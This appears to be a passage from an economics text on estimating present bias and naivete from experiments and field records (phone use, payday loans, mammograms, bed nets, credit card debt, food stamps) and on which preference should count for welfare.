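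The model behind these estimates assumes that when people pick up their phones, each hour of use seems more valuable by a fixed amount than it did in advance. The model uses this amount instead of β, and the response to the bonus makes it possible to estimate it in dollars. If $2.50 an hour changes use by 56 minutes, a change of 24.3 minutes corresponds to about $1.09 an hour.

Habits make the long-run effect larger. In the model, using the apps for one extra minute a day over three weeks adds 0.34 minutes a day to use in the next three weeks and 0.10 in the three after that. A permanent cut of one minute a day therefore weakens the habit enough to remove another half a minute, which weakens it further, until daily use has fallen by nearly two minutes. Removing the self-control problem would eventually lower use by 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent. Someone who optimized a feed for engagement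 would treat those 48 minutes as a sign of what users want.

The 31 percent estimate is less certain than the experimental results. If habits worked as the model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown over time, but it shrank slightly. The surveys also guided participants in setting limits that matched their stated ideal, so some may have set stricter limits than they would have alone. But the estimate assumes that the limits removed the whole self-control problem. If they removed only part, the true share would be higher. In a policy brief for Brookings (2026), the same economists still put the share at about a third.

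### What can go wrong with a forecast

These estimates all assume that people say what they believe, but some may say what they hope to do. Researchers can discourage this by paying for accuracy, but the payment also rewards people for doing what they predicted. A sophisticated worker who wants to do 10 tasks but expects to do 6 might use the forecast as a commitment, predicting 7 so that the reward motivates them to do one more.

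For this reason, the payday researchers paid nothing for accurate forecasts, and Cerrone and colleagues paid only 20 pence for one prediction picked at random. The phone researchers tested for this problem by offering participants either $1 or $5 for a forecast within 15 minutes of their actual use. The larger reward changed neither the average forecast nor average use, so rewards of this size do not seem to have worked as commitments.

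Researchers who infer β̂ from the value of an incentive also have to assume that money is worth about the same in every situation. The $100 reward went only to borrowers who had managed without a loan, who presumably needed the money least. If a dollar is worth 20 percent more to someone who has to borrow, an unbiased borrower would value the reward at about $36 instead of $40. The true excess would then be $16, and β̂ would be lower than it seemed.

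The hardest assumption to defend is that people mispredict their behavior only because they underestimate their present bias. An unbiased worker who thinks the tasks will be easier than they are might want to do 8 tasks, predict 8 and do 6, just like the naive worker with a β of 0.75. Ericson and Laibson list as an open question how much of people's failure to foresee procrastination comes from naivete about their bias, and how much from overconfidence about the effort required or from poor memory.

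Augenblick and Rabin's design helps with this problem because participants chose work for the same day as well as for later dates. Someone who had just discovered that the tasks were tedious should want fewer of them on every date, not only today. But Augenblick and Rabin also found evidence of projection bias, the tendency to assume that future tastes will resemble present ones. If people who are tired today expect to be tired next week, their choices for next week reflect their current tiredness as well as what they want in advance.

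People also don't always act on what they correctly predict. Participants in the phone study knew that cutting back would weaken their habit. A weaker habit would have made the bonus easier to earn, but in the weeks before it began, they cut back only 12 percent as much as the model predicts for someone who takes habits fully into account. An observer who relied on their forecasts would have greatly overestimated how far ahead they looked when choosing.

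### Separate biases for money and effort

Augenblick and Rabin also assumed that the same β and β̂ apply to money and effort. They always paid participants after the work, so they could not test this assumption in their experiment. Cerrone and colleagues show that the assumption can make people look more self-aware than they are.

Suppose a worker chooses 10 tasks in advance, predicts that they will do 7 on the day, and does 7. If one β applies to everything, it must be 0.7, and the worker has predicted their β perfectly. But the worker may discount only future effort and give future money its full weight. Then 7 is the number of tasks worth doing for the pay, and the worker chose 10 in advance because future effort seemed only 0.7 times as bad. The discount on future effort doesn't affect the choice on the day, so the worker could predict that choice correctly without knowing anything about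 their bias.

To find out whether the worker knows that they discount future effort, the observer could ask for a different prediction, namely how many tasks the worker will choose tomorrow to do the day after. A worker who knows will say 10, and one who does not will say 7.

Cerrone and colleagues asked for both kinds of prediction in a three-day online experiment and analyzed 80 people's answers. Each day, participants chose how much transcription to do at wages of 1 to 9 pence per job, and all pay arrived on the evening of day 3. Comparing choices about same-day work with choices about later work showed the bias for effort. Comparing same-day choices on day 3, when pay would also arrive that day, with those on earlier days showed the bias for money.

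| Assumption | β, effort | β̂, effort | β, money | β̂, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate factors | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Same factors for both | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The model with separate factors estimated that participants foresaw two thirds of their bias for effort (0.20 out of 0.30). Under the old assumption, the estimate from the same data is about 90 percent. The model with separate factors fit significantly better, and neither of its estimates for money differed significantly from 1.

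The estimates are imprecise because there were so few participants. In the model with separate factors, the data are consistent with participants having foreseen all of their bias for effort, or none of it. A simpler comparison of predictions for different days suggests that they foresaw some of it. The bias for money may also be larger than estimated, because the Nairobi experiment suggested that a payment arriving in the evening may not feel immediate.

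Separate present-bias factors for money and effort would also complicate the idea of a long-run preference. A single β cancels out of choices made well in advance, but two different factors would not, so even those choices could be distorted.

### Where people foresee their behavior

The table shows the share of the bias that people foresaw in each study, calculated as (1 − β̂)/(1 − β). The gym estimates come from the incentive experiment in the previous section, and the phone estimate is the ratio of minutes described above.

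| Behavior | β | β̂ | Share of the bias foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription over seven weeks | 0.83 | 0.97 to 1.01 | 18% at most |
| Gym visits | 0.55 | 0.84 | 36% |
| Transcription over three days | 0.70 to 0.79 | 0.80 to 0.88 | 57 to 67% |
| Phone use | – | – | 75% |
| Payday loans | 0.74 to 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.87 | 76 to 92% |

The two transcription experiments produced considerably different estimates of self-knowledge, and the assumption about money does not explain why. Correcting that assumption lowered the estimate in the three-day experiment, so a similar correction to the other experiment would probably widen the gap. Cerrone and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to predict their choices one day ahead than one week ahead.

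Payday loan borrowers seem to get better at predicting their own borrowing with experience. Borrowers who had taken out three or fewer loans in the previous six months underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points, while more experienced borrowers were right on average. The two groups borrowed again about as often, so the difference came mostly from the experienced borrowers' higher predictions.

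This comparison is between different people, so something other than experience could explain the difference. The payday researchers doubt this, because their model implies that self-aware people borrow less often. Self-aware people should then be rarer among frequent borrowers, which would make those borrowers' forecasts worse.

Experience cannot be the whole explanation, since gym members also get plenty of practice and still overestimate how often they will go. The payday researchers suggest that people learn faster when mistakes are expensive and feedback is clear. People predicted their phone use fairly accurately even though its harms are small and hard to notice, which does not fit this account well. The surveys may have helped by showing them their recent average just before asking for a forecast.

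Someone who expects next month to resemble last month can forecast well without understanding why they behave as they do, but should forecast badly when circumstances change. Payday borrowers fit this pattern. They predicted their ordinary borrowing almost perfectly but expected the $100 reward to have five times its actual effect, and experienced borrowers were no better than others at predicting their borrowing under the reward. Phone users did much better with an unfamiliar incentive. They predicted that the bonus would reduce their use by 52 minutes a day, and the actual reduction was 56 minutes.

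## Field records combined with an assumed model

Researchers have to make a special effort to collect plans, prices and forecasts. Most records of behavior, such as bank statements, clinic visits and tax returns, show only what people did, and without further assumptions any β fits them. To estimate β from such records, economists add a restriction on the person's utility and a model of their situation, which covers what they earn, what each option costs and what may happen next.

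### Variables that affect only the future

One common restriction, called an exclusion restriction, is that some observed variable affects future payoffs but not today's. Suppose all the members of a gym find today's session equally unpleasant. If they go today, one group will receive a reward worth 1 unit of utility next month, a second group will receive the same reward in two months, and a third will receive nothing. The reward doesn't change how the session feels, so any difference in attendance must come from how much people care about the future.

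Suppose β is 0.6, δ is 0.95 per month, and going today doesn't change members' later choices. A reward one month away then adds βδ = 0.57 to the value of going, and a reward two months away adds βδ² = 0.54. If half of the unrewarded group go, the choice rule from the earlier gym example implies that 63.9 percent of the group rewarded after one month will go, and 63.2 percent of the group rewarded after two months.

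An observer can calculate the two weights from these percentages. Dividing the second weight by the first gives δ, and dividing the first by δ gives β. But the whole calculation depends on a difference of 0.7 percentage points in attendance. The table shows how β and δ change if each estimated weight is off by 0.03.

| | Weight at one month | Weight at two months | δ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
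| Both too high | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| First too high, second too low | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| First too low, second too high | 0.54 | 0.57 | 1.06 | 0.51 |

The product of β and δ stays between 0.54 and 0.60 throughout, so the observer knows fairly well how people weigh today against next month, but much less about how they weigh the distant future. The true weight on a payoff ten months away is 0.36, while the last two rows of the table imply weights of 0.14 and 0.90.

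If each weight has a standard error of 0.03 and the errors are independent, the standard error of β is about 0.07. Even that precision requires about 4,800 people in each rewarded group, assuming the observer already knows exactly how often the unrewarded members go. Lowering the standard error of β to 0.02 would require about 60,000 people per group.

Comparing rewards further apart in time would narrow the estimate of β. If the second reward came after a year, the same errors of 0.03 would leave β between 0.56 and 0.64. But people make many other choices in a year, and the observer would have to model the ones that affect what today's choice is worth. Field records also rarely show how much a future payoff is worth to someone, so the model has to supply that value.

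### Mammograms and a failed proof

Fang and Wang (2010; journal version 2015) applied this idea to breast cancer screening in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*. They used 12,307 observations of 7,021 American women aged 51 to 64, about a quarter of whom had not had a recent mammogram. In their model, a mammogram is unpleasant now and lowers the chance of dying or being in bad health two years later.

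One of their excluded variables was whether a woman's mother was still alive or had lived past 70. Women with long-lived mothers were less likely to die within two years and less likely to have a mammogram. If a mother's long life improves her daughter's prospects without changing how unpleasant a mammogram is, the difference in screening reflects how much the daughters care about their future health.

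Fang and Wang estimated both β and δ at about 0.72, with standard errors of 0.07 and 0.09. When they used information about fathers instead of mothers, both estimates were between 0.75 and 0.80. They estimated β̂ at almost exactly 1 in both cases, which would mean that the women were unaware of their present bias.

These estimates depend on several other excluded variables, including education, marriage and health insurance. Insurance is a doubtful choice because an insured woman may pay less for a mammogram today. The model's two-year "present", set by the interval between surveys, is also awkward because the discomfort of a mammogram lasts minutes.

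Fang and Wang also offered a proof that data of this kind almost always determine β, β̂ and δ, but Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on “Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting”*, showed that the proof fails. It relies on having more equations than unknowns, which does not guarantee a unique solution. For example, if three measurements each give the sum of the same two unknown numbers, and that sum is 10, there are three equations and two unknowns, but the numbers could be 4 and 6 or 1 and 9.

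The theorem behind the proof shows that for almost all imaginable data sets, no parameter values fit, just as three measurements picked at random would almost never agree. The data sets that the model can produce are among the rare exceptions, so the theorem implies nothing about how many parameter values fit them. Fang and Wang nevertheless concluded from it that when data come from the model, only the true values fit. Abbring and Daljord add that Fang and Wang never checked one of the theorem's conditions.

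Marc Chan relied on the same intuition in *Welfare Dependence and Self-Control*, a 2017 study of welfare receipt. Abbring and colleagues emphasize that the failed proof does not invalidate Chan's results. They think their own theorems confirm that data can determine the parameters of Chan's model, and possibly those of Fang and Wang's.

A time limit on welfare benefits can provide a natural exclusion restriction, because the number of months a person has left affects their future but not this month's check. The restriction would fail if caseworkers put more pressure on people close to the limit, because claiming would then be less pleasant today.

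### Asking about beliefs

In *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2025) used people's expectations as the excluded variable. They studied insecticide-treated bed nets in rural Odisha, India, where malaria is common. Most people thought that nets worked and that malaria was costly, but nearly half of the households bought none, even though they could buy them on credit.

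The researchers asked people what they expected to happen. Households in the same circumstances may have different expectations, which should affect how much a net is worth to them later without changing the cost of buying it today. They also asked people about their time preferences, but used the answers only as imperfect signals of whether each person was unbiased, naive or sophisticated.

They estimated that about a third of people had no present bias, half were naive and a sixth were sophisticated. Their preferred estimates of β were 0.06 for naive people and 0.16 for sophisticated ones, which are both very low. Someone with a β of 0.06 would refuse 1 unit of discomfort today even for 16 units of benefit soon afterward.

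Measurement error may be part of the explanation. If people's answers about their beliefs are partly guesswork, their purchases will respond only weakly to those answers, and they will seem to care little about the future. A household that is short of cash or distrusts the lender may also turn down a net that it values highly. The estimates also depend on the model. Mahajan and colleagues found an even stronger bias when they assumed that all types have the same utilities.

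The households could also choose a contract that included two later re-treatments with insecticide, without which nets lose their effectiveness. The researchers designed it as a commitment for people who know they will put off re-treatment. But naive households bought it more often than sophisticated ones, which is another reason not to treat buying a commitment as proof of self-knowledge.

### Why the two factors are hard to separate

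Abbring and colleagues worked out what exclusion restrictions can establish for sophisticated people. In the earlier piano example, which illustrates their argument, the observer learned that being in form was worth 1.43 on the third and last evening. Suppose that practice on the second evening always carries over for some players but only half the time for others, and that practicing feels the same to both groups. Practicing then gains the first group 0.72 more, on average, on the third evening than it gains the second group. If this difference makes practicing on the second evening worth 0.43 more to the first group, then βδ must be 0.6.

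Second-evening comparisons cannot separate β from δ, however many there are, because only one evening remains and its payoff always has the weight βδ. The observer needs choices from the first evening, when players also consider an evening two steps away. Even then, β and δ appear in the equation mostly as a product. Only one term has an extra δ without an extra β, so the observer has to use that term to separate the two factors.

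Abbring and colleagues proved that two suitable exclusion restrictions are enough, in theory, to narrow β and δ to a finite number of possible pairs, although more than one pair may remain. For models without present bias, *Identifying the discount factor* (Abbring and Daljord, 2020) similarly shows that an exclusion restriction generally narrows δ to a finite set of values.

In practice the data can still leave β very uncertain. Abbring and colleagues simulated a million people making choices over three periods, with a β of 0.8 and a δ of 0.5. Given the exact choice probabilities, their method recovered both numbers, but a long, curved band of other pairs fit almost as well. When they drew 100 samples of simulated choices, the estimates were scattered along the curve on which β times δ is 0.4, so the product was fairly precise but β and δ individually were not.

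An observer who assumed no present bias would not notice the problem. In the same simulation, a model without β estimated δ at 0.40, the product of the true β and δ. That estimate would describe quite accurately how people weigh this period against the next, but badly understate how much they care about later periods relative to each other. Rawat and Rust show that inverse reinforcement learning uses much the same mathematics, so it is exposed to the same error.

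Abbring and colleagues also studied margarine purchases, using 3,400 usable comparisons. They assumed that a rival brand's price affects what a shopper expects to pay in the future but not how much the shopper enjoys their own brand today. An earlier analysis of the same data that left out present bias had estimated δ at 0.41 per week, which would give a pleasure four weeks away less than 3 percent of the weight of one today. Present bias might explain such a low number. Abbring and colleagues report that β and δ were again hard to separate, but they have not released their estimates because the data are proprietary.

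In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, Tsubota (2022) used changes in behavior as a final period approaches. If an activity is always equally pleasant, apart from random variation, people's choices should change over time only because less of the future remains. Tsubota proved that these changes determine both β and δ for a sophisticated person if some pairs of options or situations give the same immediate utility and the records are long enough. With five possible situations, the observer needs at least 14 periods.

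Tsubota's simulations show that the method needs a lot of data to estimate β precisely. With 10,000 people, 16 periods and a true β of 0.85, the standard error of β was still 0.20, too large to confidently distinguish this mild bias from no bias or from a β of 0.5. With a true β of 0.7, the standard error was 0.29. The estimates of immediate utility were much more precise, so an observer who can safely assume stable tastes may learn what people enjoy today without learning how biased they are.

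*Identification of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Wang, Weiergraeber and Xiao, 2023) uses an action that ends the decision problem, such as retiring for good, after which the observer has no later choices to model. The method also requires stable utility, but it covers both naive and sophisticated people, and the observer does not have to set the utility of one option to zero.

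Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for more direct evidence of the preference reversals that define present bias, such as people's willingness to restrict their own future choices. The gym and bed net studies suggest that this evidence would need careful interpretation. Other economists have looked for patterns in field data that would be hard to explain without present bias.

### High-interest debt beside long-term savings

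Many American households borrow on credit cards at high interest while building wealth in houses and retirement accounts. Laibson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Discount Functions with Consumption Choices over the Lifecycle*, used this combination to estimate β. They studied households that had a credit card and whose head had finished high school but not college. Among those aged 21 to 30, 64 percent carried high-interest card debt from one month to the next. Among those aged 51 to 60, half did, yet the households with debt had average wealth of 4.65 times the average income for their age.

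A simple case without risk or changes in income shows why a single discount factor, δ, struggles to explain why people both borrow at 11 percent and save at 5 percent. Someone will borrow at 11 percent only if they value a dollar next year at less than 1/1.11, or about 90 cents today. They will save at 5 percent only if they value it at more than 1/1.05, or about 95 cents, so no constant δ satisfies both conditions.

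Present bias can explain both choices. Laibson and colleagues estimated β at 0.53 and δ at 0.99. People with these parameters discount next year by 48 percent relative to this year, but each year after that by only 1 percent relative to the one before. They borrow to spend now, and in an unusually good year they put the extra money into assets they can't easily spend later.

The full model also includes uncertain income, children, retirement benefits and death. Laibson and colleagues chose β, δ and a measure of risk aversion to match 16 statistics about debt and wealth at different ages. Without present bias, the model could match either the debt or the wealth but not both. The main version assumes people are naive. Assuming sophistication gives similar results, so these data are little help in estimating β̂.

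The standard error of β is 0.11, but changing the assumed interest rate can move the estimate by far more than that. Laibson and colleagues assumed that card debt costs 11 percent a year after inflation. If the rate is 6 percent instead, the estimate of β is close to 1. In the simple case above, people would then borrow if they valued next year's dollar at less than about 94 cents and save if they valued it at more than 95 cents. These thresholds are so close that ordinary ups and downs in income could explain why households both borrow and save.

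The treatment of risk aversion has also affected the results. In a 2007 version by Laibson, Repetto and Tobacman, the short-term discount rate was 40 percent when they fixed the level of risk aversion in advance and 15 percent when they estimated it together with the discount rates. The latest version also estimates risk aversion and the discount rates together but gets a short-term rate of 48 percent. A β of 0.53 therefore depends on assumptions about households' finances that can't be verified from the debt and wealth data alone.

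### Eating between food-stamp payments

A shorter cycle avoids some of these problems, because interest rates hardly matter within a month. In *Is There a Daily Discount Rate?* (2005), Jesse Shapiro found that American food-stamp recipients' calorie intake fell by 10 to 15 percent over the month between payments. Recipients know when the next payment will arrive, so a patient person would try to spread the food evenly.

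Constant discounting is a poor explanation for the decline in consumption. If a person's enjoyment of food rises with the logarithm of the amount eaten, their consumption each day would be δ times what it was the day before. A decline of 10 to 15 percent over 30 days then implies that they give a meal a year away between 13 and 27 percent of the weight of a meal today. People that impatient would hardly ever plan for the following year.

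Present bias can produce the same decline without such extreme long-run impatience. If δ is 1 and n days remain, a biased person eats 1/(1 + β(n − 1)) of the remaining food, while an unbiased person eats 1/n. Over 30 days, a β of about 0.96 or 0.97 is enough to produce a decline of 10 to 15 percent.

The two values of β describe different trade-offs, because the present lasts a day in this calculation and a year in the life-cycle model. So they don't show that food-stamp recipients are less biased than households with credit card debt. With a β of 0.53 applied to single days, the calculation would predict that people eat 95 percent less on the last day of the month than on the first. An observer therefore can't take a β from one study and use it in a model with periods of a different length.

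The food-stamp evidence depends on the assumption that people want roughly the same amount of food every day and can store it. But fresh food spoils, and families may enjoy a few large meals just after shopping. And if people hardly mind uneven meals, less impatience is needed to explain the decline. Shapiro concluded that the data are inconsistent with several such alternatives, including the last.

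### Job search in Hungary

Unemployment benefits that drop on a known date give people a reason to look harder for work or to save beforehand. In 2005 Hungary switched from a benefit schedule with one cut to a schedule with two, while keeping overall generosity about the same. Stefano DellaVigna, Attila Lindner, Balázs Reizer and Johannes Schmieder studied the change in *Reference-Dependent Job Search* (2017) and found that people became more likely to leave unemployment just before a benefit cut and especially just after it.

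A standard model has trouble explaining the second part of this pattern, because someone who knows a cut is coming should already have adjusted. The researchers explained it with reference dependence, in which people judge their income against its recent level and particularly dislike falling below it. After a cut, people search harder because the loss is recent, then less as they get used to the lower income.

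A patient person would save before the cut and feel it less, so the model fits the data only with considerable impatience. Laibson and colleagues report the resulting estimate of β, the present-bias parameter, as 0.58. The estimate depends on how the model treats losses and on whether unemployed people could have saved. Someone whose benefits barely cover food and rent will feel the full effect of a cut, however patient they are.

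### Plans to pay off credit cards

In *Sticking to Your Plan* (2021), Theresa Kuchler and Michaela Pagel used data from an online service for people who wanted to pay off debt. Unusually, the data included users' own repayment plans as well as their income, spending and card balances. Many users failed to follow their plans.

Kuchler and Pagel measured each user's short-run impatience by how much their spending rose after a paycheck, rather than estimating a single β. Their model implies that for sophisticated people this response should depend on how much money they have available, because they expect their future selves to overspend, but that for naive people it should not. They used this difference to classify users as sophisticated or naive, without asking anyone for a forecast.

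Among the users classified as sophisticated, those who seemed more impatient paid off less debt, and their plans predicted repayment better than naive users' plans did. This link between spending and repayment makes present bias more plausible than broken plans alone would. But people may also spend more after payday because bills are due then or they had run out of cash, and an unexpected expense can disrupt both spending and repayment. The users had sought help with debt, so they may not resemble other cardholders.

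### Filing taxes near the deadline

Heidhues and Strack proved that an observer can't infer β from when people finish a task without knowing more about how the burden of doing it varies from day to day. In *Procrastination in the Field* (2023), Seung-Keun Martinez, Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger made an assumption about this variation and used records of about 22,000 low-income American tax filers to work out when people without present bias would file. Actual filing times differed substantially from this benchmark, especially near the deadline.

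Laibson and colleagues report a preferred β estimate of 0.86. Mahajan and colleagues note that this estimate assumes a δ of 1. A wrong assumption about daily costs could by itself produce an estimate of this size, as it did in Heidhues and Strack's examples.

Martinez and colleagues also found that the model with present bias better predicted how filing times responded to the government's 2008 stimulus payments, a response they had not used to estimate the model. In a separate sample of about 1,100 people, those who showed present bias in an experiment also departed further from the unbiased benchmark. These results support present bias as part of the explanation, but they do not confirm that β is 0.86.

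### Comparing the estimates

Laibson and colleagues list other field estimates of β that range from 0.34, for low-income households receiving tax refunds, to 0.9, for three quarters of the unemployed households in another study. They note that experiments tend to give higher values than field studies. Low estimates are also more common for people with low incomes. In Daniele Paserman's study of job search, β was 0.40 for low-income workers and 0.89 for high-income ones.

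Poverty may make people more present-biased, but the same pattern could arise if the models leave out constraints that poor people face. If a model ignores a reason to take money now, such as an overdue bill, its estimate of β will be too low. Studies of payday loans suggest how much the method may matter. Paige Skiba and Jeremy Tobacman estimated β at 0.50 by fitting a model to borrowing records. The Indiana study in the previous section, which also used borrowers' forecasts, put it between 0.74 and 0.83. The two studies looked at different borrowers, so the method may not explain the whole gap.

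The table lists what each of the main estimates depends on. The figure for food stamps comes from the simple calculation above.

| Behavior | Source of variation | Estimated β | Main assumption | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Parents' longevity and other background variables | About 0.72 | These variables do not affect the cost of screening today | Insurance and education make screening easier |
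| Bed nets | Beliefs about the future | 0.06 (naive), 0.16 (sophisticated) | Reported beliefs are accurate and do not affect today's costs | Guesswork in the answers, lack of cash, distrust |
| Card debt beside savings | Debt and wealth at different ages | 0.53 | Card debt costs 11% a year after inflation | Cheaper borrowing combined with income shocks |
| Food stamps | Days since the last payment | 0.96 to 0.97 per day | People want to eat evenly and can store food | Spoilage, or little dislike of uneven meals |
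| Job search | A change in the timing of benefit cuts | 0.58 | People dislike falling below their recent income, and could save | No spare money to save |
| Credit card repayment | Paychecks and available money | No single estimate | Spending after payday reflects impatience | Bills due on payday, unexpected expenses |
| Tax filing | Days left before the deadline | 0.86 | A particular distribution of daily costs, with δ = 1 | A different distribution of costs |

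## Whether the long-run preference is the one that counts

Even if economists had perfect data and knew that someone's β was exactly 0.6, they would not know whether to respect the person's wish, the day before, to exercise or the wish to stay home when the time comes.

Calling β a bias gives priority to the earlier wish, but Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018) point out in *Behavioral Public Economics* that the β-δ model fits the opposite view equally well. People may be happiest when they live in the moment, and their mistake may be to think too abstractly when they plan. On that view, the person in the exercise example weighs the session correctly on the day, when the 6 units of discomfort count in full and the later benefit of 8 counts as 4.8. The person makes the error the day before, when the discomfort seems as remote as the benefit. Both views use the same formula and the same β, so they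 predict the same choices, and no amount of choice data could show which is right.

Defining a bias as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences is circular, because economists infer true preferences from the choices they consider unbiased. The phrase "weakness of will" is circular too, since it assumes that the person really wanted what they had planned.

*Three anchorings*, an essay on how AI systems might learn human preferences, describes people who name a price for chocolates after thinking about the last two digits of their social security number. The digits influence the price, and nearly everyone calls that a bias. Paying more for chocolates that taste better is clearly a preference. Paying less because the vendor is rude could be either, and present bias seems closest to that case.

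### The case for setting β to 1

O'Donoghue and Rabin judge welfare by the long-run criterion, which uses the β-δ formula with β set to 1. By this measure the exercise session is worth 8 − 6 = 2, and the person who stays home loses 2 units. Ericson and Laibson report that the usual justification for this criterion is that the long-run preference persists. If the session is on day 100, then on each of the 99 days before it the person favors going, and they change their mind only on the day itself.

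In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008; journal version 2009), Bernheim and Rangel raise two problems with this majority vote. First, the result depends on what is counted. Counting days favors exercising, but counting actual decisions may favor staying home if people usually decide on the day. Second, the minority view may be the better one, because people may understand their needs best when those needs are immediate and concrete.

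Bernheim and Rangel also offer an argument that supports the long-run criterion when the present is short. Suppose we consider only decisions in which people settle all their remaining spending at once rather than in stages. The best lifetime plan is then the one the person would choose at the very start. That plan applies β only to the trade-off between the first period and everything after it, so if a period lasts a day, the plan is almost identical to the best one under the long-run criterion.

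The proof favors the first day's view only because we lack evidence of the other days' views. Nobody can choose what has already happened, so choices can't show what a person on day 50 would have wanted for days 1 to 49. The proof also applies only to spending that people can shift gradually between periods, so it doesn't settle a yes-or-no question such as whether to go to the gym tomorrow.

It is also unclear how long the present lasts. Ericson and Laibson describe an experiment by Augenblick in which people discounted unpleasant work by 6 percent when it was a few hours away, 9 percent at a day and 13 percent at a week. In the life-cycle model of credit card debt, setting β to 1 overrides how people weigh a whole year's spending against the future, and that weighting is harder to dismiss as a passing impulse.

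### Counting every choice

Bernheim and Rangel prefer to leave the conflict unresolved unless there is independent evidence against one of the choices. In their framework, one option is better than another if the person never chooses the second when both are available. They prove that these rankings never form a cycle, and that no other rule can rank more options without overruling some of the person's choices.

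The person in the exercise example chooses to go in advance and to stay home on the day, so neither option is better. Adding money makes some comparisons possible. Suppose a dollar paid later is worth one unit and the only choices are between going and staying home. In advance, the person would give up to $2 to go. On the day, they would need to receive $2 to go, since 0.6 × (8 + 2) = 6. Going with a bonus of more than $2 is therefore better than staying home, and going at a charge of more than $2 is worse. Between those amounts, the framework doesn't rank the two options.

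Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks far fewer options when decisions made in stages also count. Suppose β is 0.95 per day and δ is 1. A reward of 4 units in 30 days is obviously better than 1 unit on the same date. But a sophisticated person might still lock in the smaller reward today if keeping the larger one meant 30 days of chances to swap it for something smaller and sooner, and they expected to give in. Bernheim and Rangel's theorem implies that one reward in 30 days is unambiguously better than another only if it is more than 4.4 times as large. They acknowledge that with numbers like these, their rule may be useful only over short periods.

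This caution makes more sense when there is no obvious reason to trust one choice over another. Bernheim and Taubinsky mention studies in which the weather at the moment of choice affected decisions with no immediate consequences. They know of no objective grounds for saying that rain biases people and sunshine doesn't, or the reverse. There may be no settled preference to discover if people work out what they want only when they have to choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also raise this possibility in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. But someone who has to give advice about tomorrow's exercise session still has to rank the options.

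### When resisting is costly

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), avoid the conflict between present and future selves. In their model, people have one consistent set of preferences, but they care about the options they face as well as the one they choose. Turning down a tempting option is unpleasant in itself. The value of having a particular set of options is

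max(u + v) − max v

where u is how good an option would be without temptation, v is how tempting it is, and each maximum covers all the available options.

In the exercise example, u is 2 for going and 0 for staying home. Suppose staying home is more tempting by 3 units. If the person goes when they could have stayed home, the session is worth 2 − 3 = −1, so they stay home, and this is not a mistake. But if they had ruled out staying home the day before, they would have had nothing to resist, and going would have been worth 2.

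Now suppose staying home is more tempting by only 1 unit. The person goes whether or not staying home is an option, but going is worth 1 if they have to resist temptation and 2 if they don't. Removing an option can therefore help someone who would never have chosen it.

The table shows how much better or worse off each change would make the person, compared with leaving them to decide on the day.

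| Change | Long-run criterion | Every choice counts | Costly temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trainer talks them into going when they would have stayed home | +2 | Between −2 and +2 | −1 |
| They rule out staying home the day before, when they would otherwise have stayed home | +2 | Between −2 and +2 | +2 |
| They rule out staying home the day before, when they would have gone anyway | 0 | 0 | +1 |

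Exercise is the better choice in advance under both the long-run criterion and the temptation model, but the two differ on how to bring it about. Under the long-run criterion, a persuasive reminder is as good as a binding commitment, whereas in the temptation model, a reminder that leaves the temptation in place can make the person worse off. Ericson and Laibson add that a smoking ban might help former smokers who would have resisted anyway, and that having social media on a phone might make people worse off even when they aren't using it.

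An experiment by Séverine Toussaert suggests that such costs exist. Participants could do a paid task or read a story, and about a third preferred not to have the option of reading. Most participants predicted that they would do the task anyway, so they don't seem to have wanted the restriction to change their behavior. They also performed worse at the task when the story was available. But the situation was unusual because almost everyone resisted. Ericson and Laibson note that when temptation is strong enough that people always give in, the model can predict the same behavior as present bias.

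If people care about the experience of choosing, their choices may not show what would be best for them. Bernheim and Taubinsky give the example of Norma, who splits some money equally with a friend because she would feel responsible if the friend got nothing. She secretly wishes someone else would give her all of it. If anyone asks her which outcome she prefers, she becomes responsible again and chooses the equal split, so none of her choices can reveal the wish.

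Economists can avoid this problem by assuming that people feel temptation only when the consequences are immediate. A choice made the day before would then show what the person wants when not tempted. But like the long-run criterion, this assumption gives the earlier choice a special status that choices alone can't justify.

### Evidence that a choice was a mistake

Bernheim and Taubinsky propose a way to identify mistakes without knowing a person's true preferences. They look for cases where someone chooses differently in two situations and misunderstands the options or their consequences in only one of them, despite having the necessary information. Bernheim and Rangel's example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road. They know the traffic comes from the right, and they would wait if they were paying attention.

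Someone who decided yesterday to go to the gym but skips it today doesn't obviously misunderstand anything. They know how unpleasant exercise is and how much good it would do them. Bernheim and Taubinsky find little general evidence that people misunderstand their options when the consequences are immediate.

Addiction may be an exception. Bernheim and Rangel argue that addictive drugs disrupt a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards. When users encounter a familiar cue, this system exaggerates the reward to come, so they choose based on false information. This evidence is specific to addiction, so it doesn't show that present bias in general is a mistake.

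A failed forecast can also show that a person misunderstood a choice, though often it is the earlier one. A naive person who joins a gym expecting to go, and then doesn't, misjudged what they were buying. That mistake counts against the decision to join, not the later decision to stay home.

In the earlier example of a job that gets harder every period, the naive person's delay depends on a false forecast. If they knew they would leave the job until the deadline, when it takes about 58 units of effort instead of 1.5, they would start immediately, even counting future effort at half. Economists can therefore call this delay a mistake without deciding whether β is a bias.

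Another approach is to look at what well-informed people choose, such as the medical care doctors choose for themselves. Doctors may have different tastes from everyone else, and Bernheim and Taubinsky suggest that medical training may encourage hypochondria. This approach requires no assumption about β, but for the same reason it can't settle the exercise example. If doctors also plan to exercise and then stay home, the observer still has to decide which of their choices to follow.

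Regret is often circular evidence that the long-run preference is the one that counts. Someone who skips a planned session and regrets it the next day no longer has to face the discomfort, so they are judging it from a distance, as they did when they made the plan. Their regret would be better evidence if they said they had forgotten that the session was only twenty minutes long.

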